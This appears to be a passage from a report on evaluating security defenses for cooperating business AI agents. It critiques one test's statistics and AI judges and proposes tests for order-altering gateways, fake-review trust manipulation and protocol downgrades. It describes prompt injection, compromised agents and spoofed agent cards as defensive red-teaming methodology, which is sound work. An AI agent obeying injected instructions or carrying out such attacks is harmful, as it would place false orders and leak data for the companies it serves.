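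Containment of the compromised agent rose from 44 to 61 per cent when the identity checks were added, even though a compromised agent passes those checks because it has a valid key. Over the whole test, containment of the bulk export fell from 96 to 81 per cent, although no check made that attack easier. Nguyen and Husain treat unexplained swings of 10 to 25 points as noise.

A short calculation gives a similar range. For a containment rate *p* measured in *n* independent trials, the 95 per cent margin of error is roughly

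*1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)*

With *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 75, the margin is plus or minus 11 points. But repeating the same wording on the same model often gives the same result. If all three repeats always agreed, there would be only 25 independent trials, and the margin would be 20 points. The margin for the difference between two columns is √2 times as large, or 16 to 28 points. The compromised agent's overall 23-point rise, from 44 to 67 per cent, could therefore be chance. The rises of 60 and 55 points after the policy rules were added are too large to be chance.

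*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) studied this problem in tests of AI-written code. Repeating the tests narrowed the margins of error by at most 23 per cent, and treating every run as independent misjudged the uncertainty by a factor of about two. The paper recommends resampling whole problems instead. Company A could draw wordings at random, keeping all runs of each wording together, recalculate the containment rate, and repeat this a thousand times to see how much the rate varies. With 75 trials, it would also learn more from trying 15 wordings once on each of five models than from trying five wordings three times on each.

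### Judges that grade their own transcripts

Four of the five judges in the ATI test were also among the models under test, so they sometimes graded their own behaviour. Evidence on whether this biases the grades is mixed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) found that all four of its judges favoured customer-service agents from their own model family, though GPT-5 did so only slightly. But *SecRespond* (2026), which tests how agents respond to computer break-ins, found no noticeable favouritism.

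A single biased judge could rarely change a majority of five, and the ATI judges agreed on 96 per cent of their votes, but judges can agree and still be wrong. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), an AI judge matched its own earlier verdicts 98.2 per cent of the time but matched the benchmark's built-in scoring only 56.2 per cent of the time.

Company A can have a person grade a sample without seeing the AI verdicts. *SecRespond* did this with a security expert, whose scores were within one point of the AI judges' for 98 per cent of the items compared.

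Where possible, ordinary software should determine whether an attack succeeded. Baek and colleagues distinguish three levels of success for an attacker: changing what the model writes, changing what the agent does, and causing verifiable harm. In the pump order, these levels would be the buying agent writing that it will order 2,000 pumps, the agent sending that order, and company B accepting it. A program can check whether company B accepted the order by looking in the company's order database.

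The test should also record whether the attack reached the agent. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026), which tests web agents, counts a run as inconclusive if the agent never saw the hostile text and gave no warning. The ATI test had no such category. In the first two columns of its table, three of the five models sometimes returned empty replies, and Nguyen and Husain did not screen these out for the first 11 attacks. Empty replies do no harm, so the judges may have counted some as stopped attacks. If they did, the unprotected system was weaker than it appears in the table.

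### Older models and a simulated network

Four of the five models date from 2024, and the fifth, DeepSeek-Chat, is a service name that has covered several models. Newer models may refuse more attacks or carry out a hidden instruction more competently. Company A should therefore repeat the three hardest attacks on the model it uses, especially since attacks in *How Far Does the Poison Travel?* worked on newer models too. The model makes little difference when code refuses a request before the model runs.

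The simulation is a more serious limitation for those code checks. All eight organisations ran in one process, so no signature crossed a network. When a request passed from one organisation to the next, the only entry check was whether the partner was on the revocation list. The test therefore could not reveal a misconfigured server or a late revocation notice. Nguyen and Husain have also released ATI as a software package, but the results come from the test system.

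Tests on real software can find faults that a simulation of the design would miss. Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025), in *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols*, examined CORAL, a system in which agents work together and pay each other. They considered its design robust, with good message validation and separation between sessions, but the public software did not properly check who was connecting to its gateway or what they were allowed to do.

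### Harmless tasks and delay

Nguyen and Husain ran six harmless tasks 15 times each. Agents completed 82 of 90 trials (91 per cent) without any checks and 83 of 90 (92 per cent) with all of them. A test of this size could miss a real drop of several percentage points in the completion rate.

The choice of harmless tasks matters more. When company A orders pumps, company B's agent has to write the order into company B's database at another organisation's request. ATI's policy forbids such writes, so it would block every honest order. None of the six tasks can have required such a write, because agents completed each in at least 10 of 15 trials with the rule in force. Company A's own test should include ordinary orders, a first order from a new customer and an unusually large but legitimate one.

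The checks took about 174 microseconds for a request with one tool call, or roughly 0.02 per cent of a one-second model call. Verifying signatures took most of that time. The figure comes from one laptop and excludes network delays and heavy traffic.

### Comparing with ordinary access control

A second test also adds checks in steps, but starts with a better-protected system. In *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI*, Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues (2026) generated 2,000 artificial requests. Of these, 1,093 were attacks, 555 were requests the system should allow, and the rest were harmless in intent but broke an access rule.

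| Checks in place | Attacks blocked, of 1,093 | Legitimate requests refused, of 555 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on each role's tools and data | 737 | 0 |
| Also: the data must belong to the requester's own organisation | 790 | 0 |
| Also: a minimum trust level for delegated requests, and a limit on a risk score | 815 | 26 |
| Also: signed credentials, attestation or both | 823 | 26 |

Compared with the first row, the full set of policy rules blocked 78 more attacks. But the rule about the requester's own organisation, which an ordinary access list can enforce, blocked 53 of those. The more elaborate rules blocked only the other 25 and refused almost 5 per cent of legitimate requests. Ali and colleagues could have blocked another 92 attacks by lowering the limit on the risk score from 75 to 60, but this would have refused 77 more legitimate requests.

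In the last row, signed credentials and attestation each blocked the same eight additional attacks because the test data paired every false credential with altered software. The result therefore does not show that the two are interchangeable. Ali and colleagues then generated the two faults independently. Over ten sets of requests, 92 such attacks got past the policy rules. Credential checks alone stopped 61 of them, attestation alone stopped 58, and the two together stopped all 92.

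Company A should therefore also remove one check at a time from the complete system. If two checks catch the same attack, only the one that company A adds first appears to stop it. Removing each in turn shows whether the other can replace it.

Repeating the test on ten sets of requests also showed that the first result was optimistic. In the first set, the policy rules improved on basic access control by 7.1 percentage points, the largest gain of the ten. The gain averaged 6.2 points across all ten.

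Ali and colleagues wrote both the attacks and the rules, and tested them without a language model. They therefore also tried similar rules on AgentDojo, an existing benchmark for prompt injection. They replayed the benchmark's prepared tool calls, and the rules blocked 523 of 588 harmful goals and left 91 of 97 harmless tasks intact. Five of the six harmless tasks that failed did so because they invited a new user whose email address was on a web page but not in the company's directory. Company A could have the same problem with a new supplier.

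### Three tests that ATI leaves out

ATI's attacks cover compromised agents and some kinds of rogue operator, but not translation gateways, trust scores or downgrades. Company A therefore needs to design its own tests for those three.

**A gateway that changes orders.** Company A signs 50 varied orders and sends them through a test gateway under its control. The gateway translates honestly in some runs, and in others it adds a zero to the quantity, changes the delivery address or drops the spending limit. Company A first tests without protection, then adds the gateway's signature, then includes the signed original in the new order, and finally has company B repeat the translation. The attack succeeds if company B's database contains an order that differs in substance from the signed one. The gateway's signature should stop none of these attacks, because the gateway signs whatever it has written.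 The honest runs should include renamed and reordered fields, to show whether company B rejects correct translations. Company A could also model check bridges and replay the attack sequences this finds. Zheng and Zhang did this for single protocols, replaying sequences from their models as 42 tests on live software.

Leaks through the gateway need a separate test. *Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration* (2026) compares matched cases in which data from an MCP tool is labelled either confidential or public, and measures what reaches a remote A2A agent. Company A could put an invented price in both versions and search the outgoing messages for it.

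A test of trust scores should measure the cost of an attack, as Ramji and colleagues do, rather than its success rate, because an attacker with enough money can usually succeed. Company A sets up a registry with 100 simulated pump makers, one of which takes payment for large orders and doesn't deliver. The dishonest maker knows the scoring formula and has 500, then 5,000, then 50,000 euros to spend on false identities, sham purchases and complaints. Company A adds three defences one at a time: proof of purchase, weighting by order value, and deposits. At each step, it records the smallest budget with which the dishonest maker wins a tenth of the orders. It also includes an honest newcomer as the harmless case and counts how many sales the newcomer needs before buyers accept it.

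For a registry already in use, company A can recalculate the scores without suspicious reviews. Xiong and colleagues did this for ERC-8004, the blockchain standard for agent registries. On Ethereum, suspicious reviews affected 81 per cent of the agents that had a valid registration and a service behind it. Among the affected agents that also had other reviews, removing the suspicious ones lowered the score by a median of 15.9 points.

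**Falling back to an old version.** Both test agents support versions 1 and 2. In separate runs, an attacker deletes version 2 from the offer, poses as a partner that has only version 1, or gives the buying agent a note recommending version 1. Company A adds record binding, a minimum version and pinning in turn, and tests both first contacts and returning partners. A program checks on the server which version the agents used, then resends the order to see whether company B ships twice. Valid signatures are not enough to pass, because the signatures in the payment attack from *Beyond the Mandate* did not reveal the downgrade.

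The harmless cases are an old partner on company A's list of exceptions and a connection that fails once for an ordinary reason. For the note, company A also needs a neutral text of the same length, as in Han's test. Han repeated that test with agent software from other developers, which made it less likely that the test program had caused the downgrades.

### How mature testing is across the field

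Few published tests resemble the situation of companies A and B. Baek and colleagues examined 22 attack studies, of which 16 tested single agents and six tested several agents together. Only seven of the 22 tested a defence. Baek and colleagues also examined 11 benchmarks, ten of them for single agents. These counts cover only the work they selected, and most of the benchmarks come from the same 22 studies.

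*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 works that evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. Sixteen tested a defence as well as an attack. Researchers could have tried the same attack on a single agent in 21 of the works, but did so in only six. Without that comparison, a test cannot show whether working in a group made the problem worse. To make this comparison, Company A could show a hostile catalogue to its buying agent alone, and then to the same agent with its helpers.

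Results from different studies are also hard to compare. Yang and colleagues found 13 works that calculated an attack success rate, but the works defined attempts and successes differently. In the two tests above, ATI stopped 52 per cent of prompt injections, and the system that Ali and colleagues built stopped 53 per cent. These figures can't show which system is safer, because the first comes from AI judges reading transcripts of live models and the second from a program that accepted or refused artificial records.

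Some tests use real agent protocols. *A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) ran six kinds of attack, alongside harmless tasks, on the A2A project's official demonstration systems for travel, healthcare and finance. In one attack, an agent had to pick the genuine agent card from a set that included ten altered versions. In another, the attacker sent a link to an internal file and succeeded if the system returned a secret marker text, so nobody had to judge the result. Several attacks succeeded every time, though demonstration systems may be less well protected than commercial ones.

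The largest gap concerns companies that have never dealt with each other. In 42 of the 44 works that Yang and colleagues examined, the set of agents was fixed before the test began. The other two let a system create a limited number of new agents, but under a single administrator. Company A's test should therefore begin before the first order, with two separately run test companies that register, find each other and trade. One of them should then revoke its agent's key, so company A can measure how long the other keeps accepting it.
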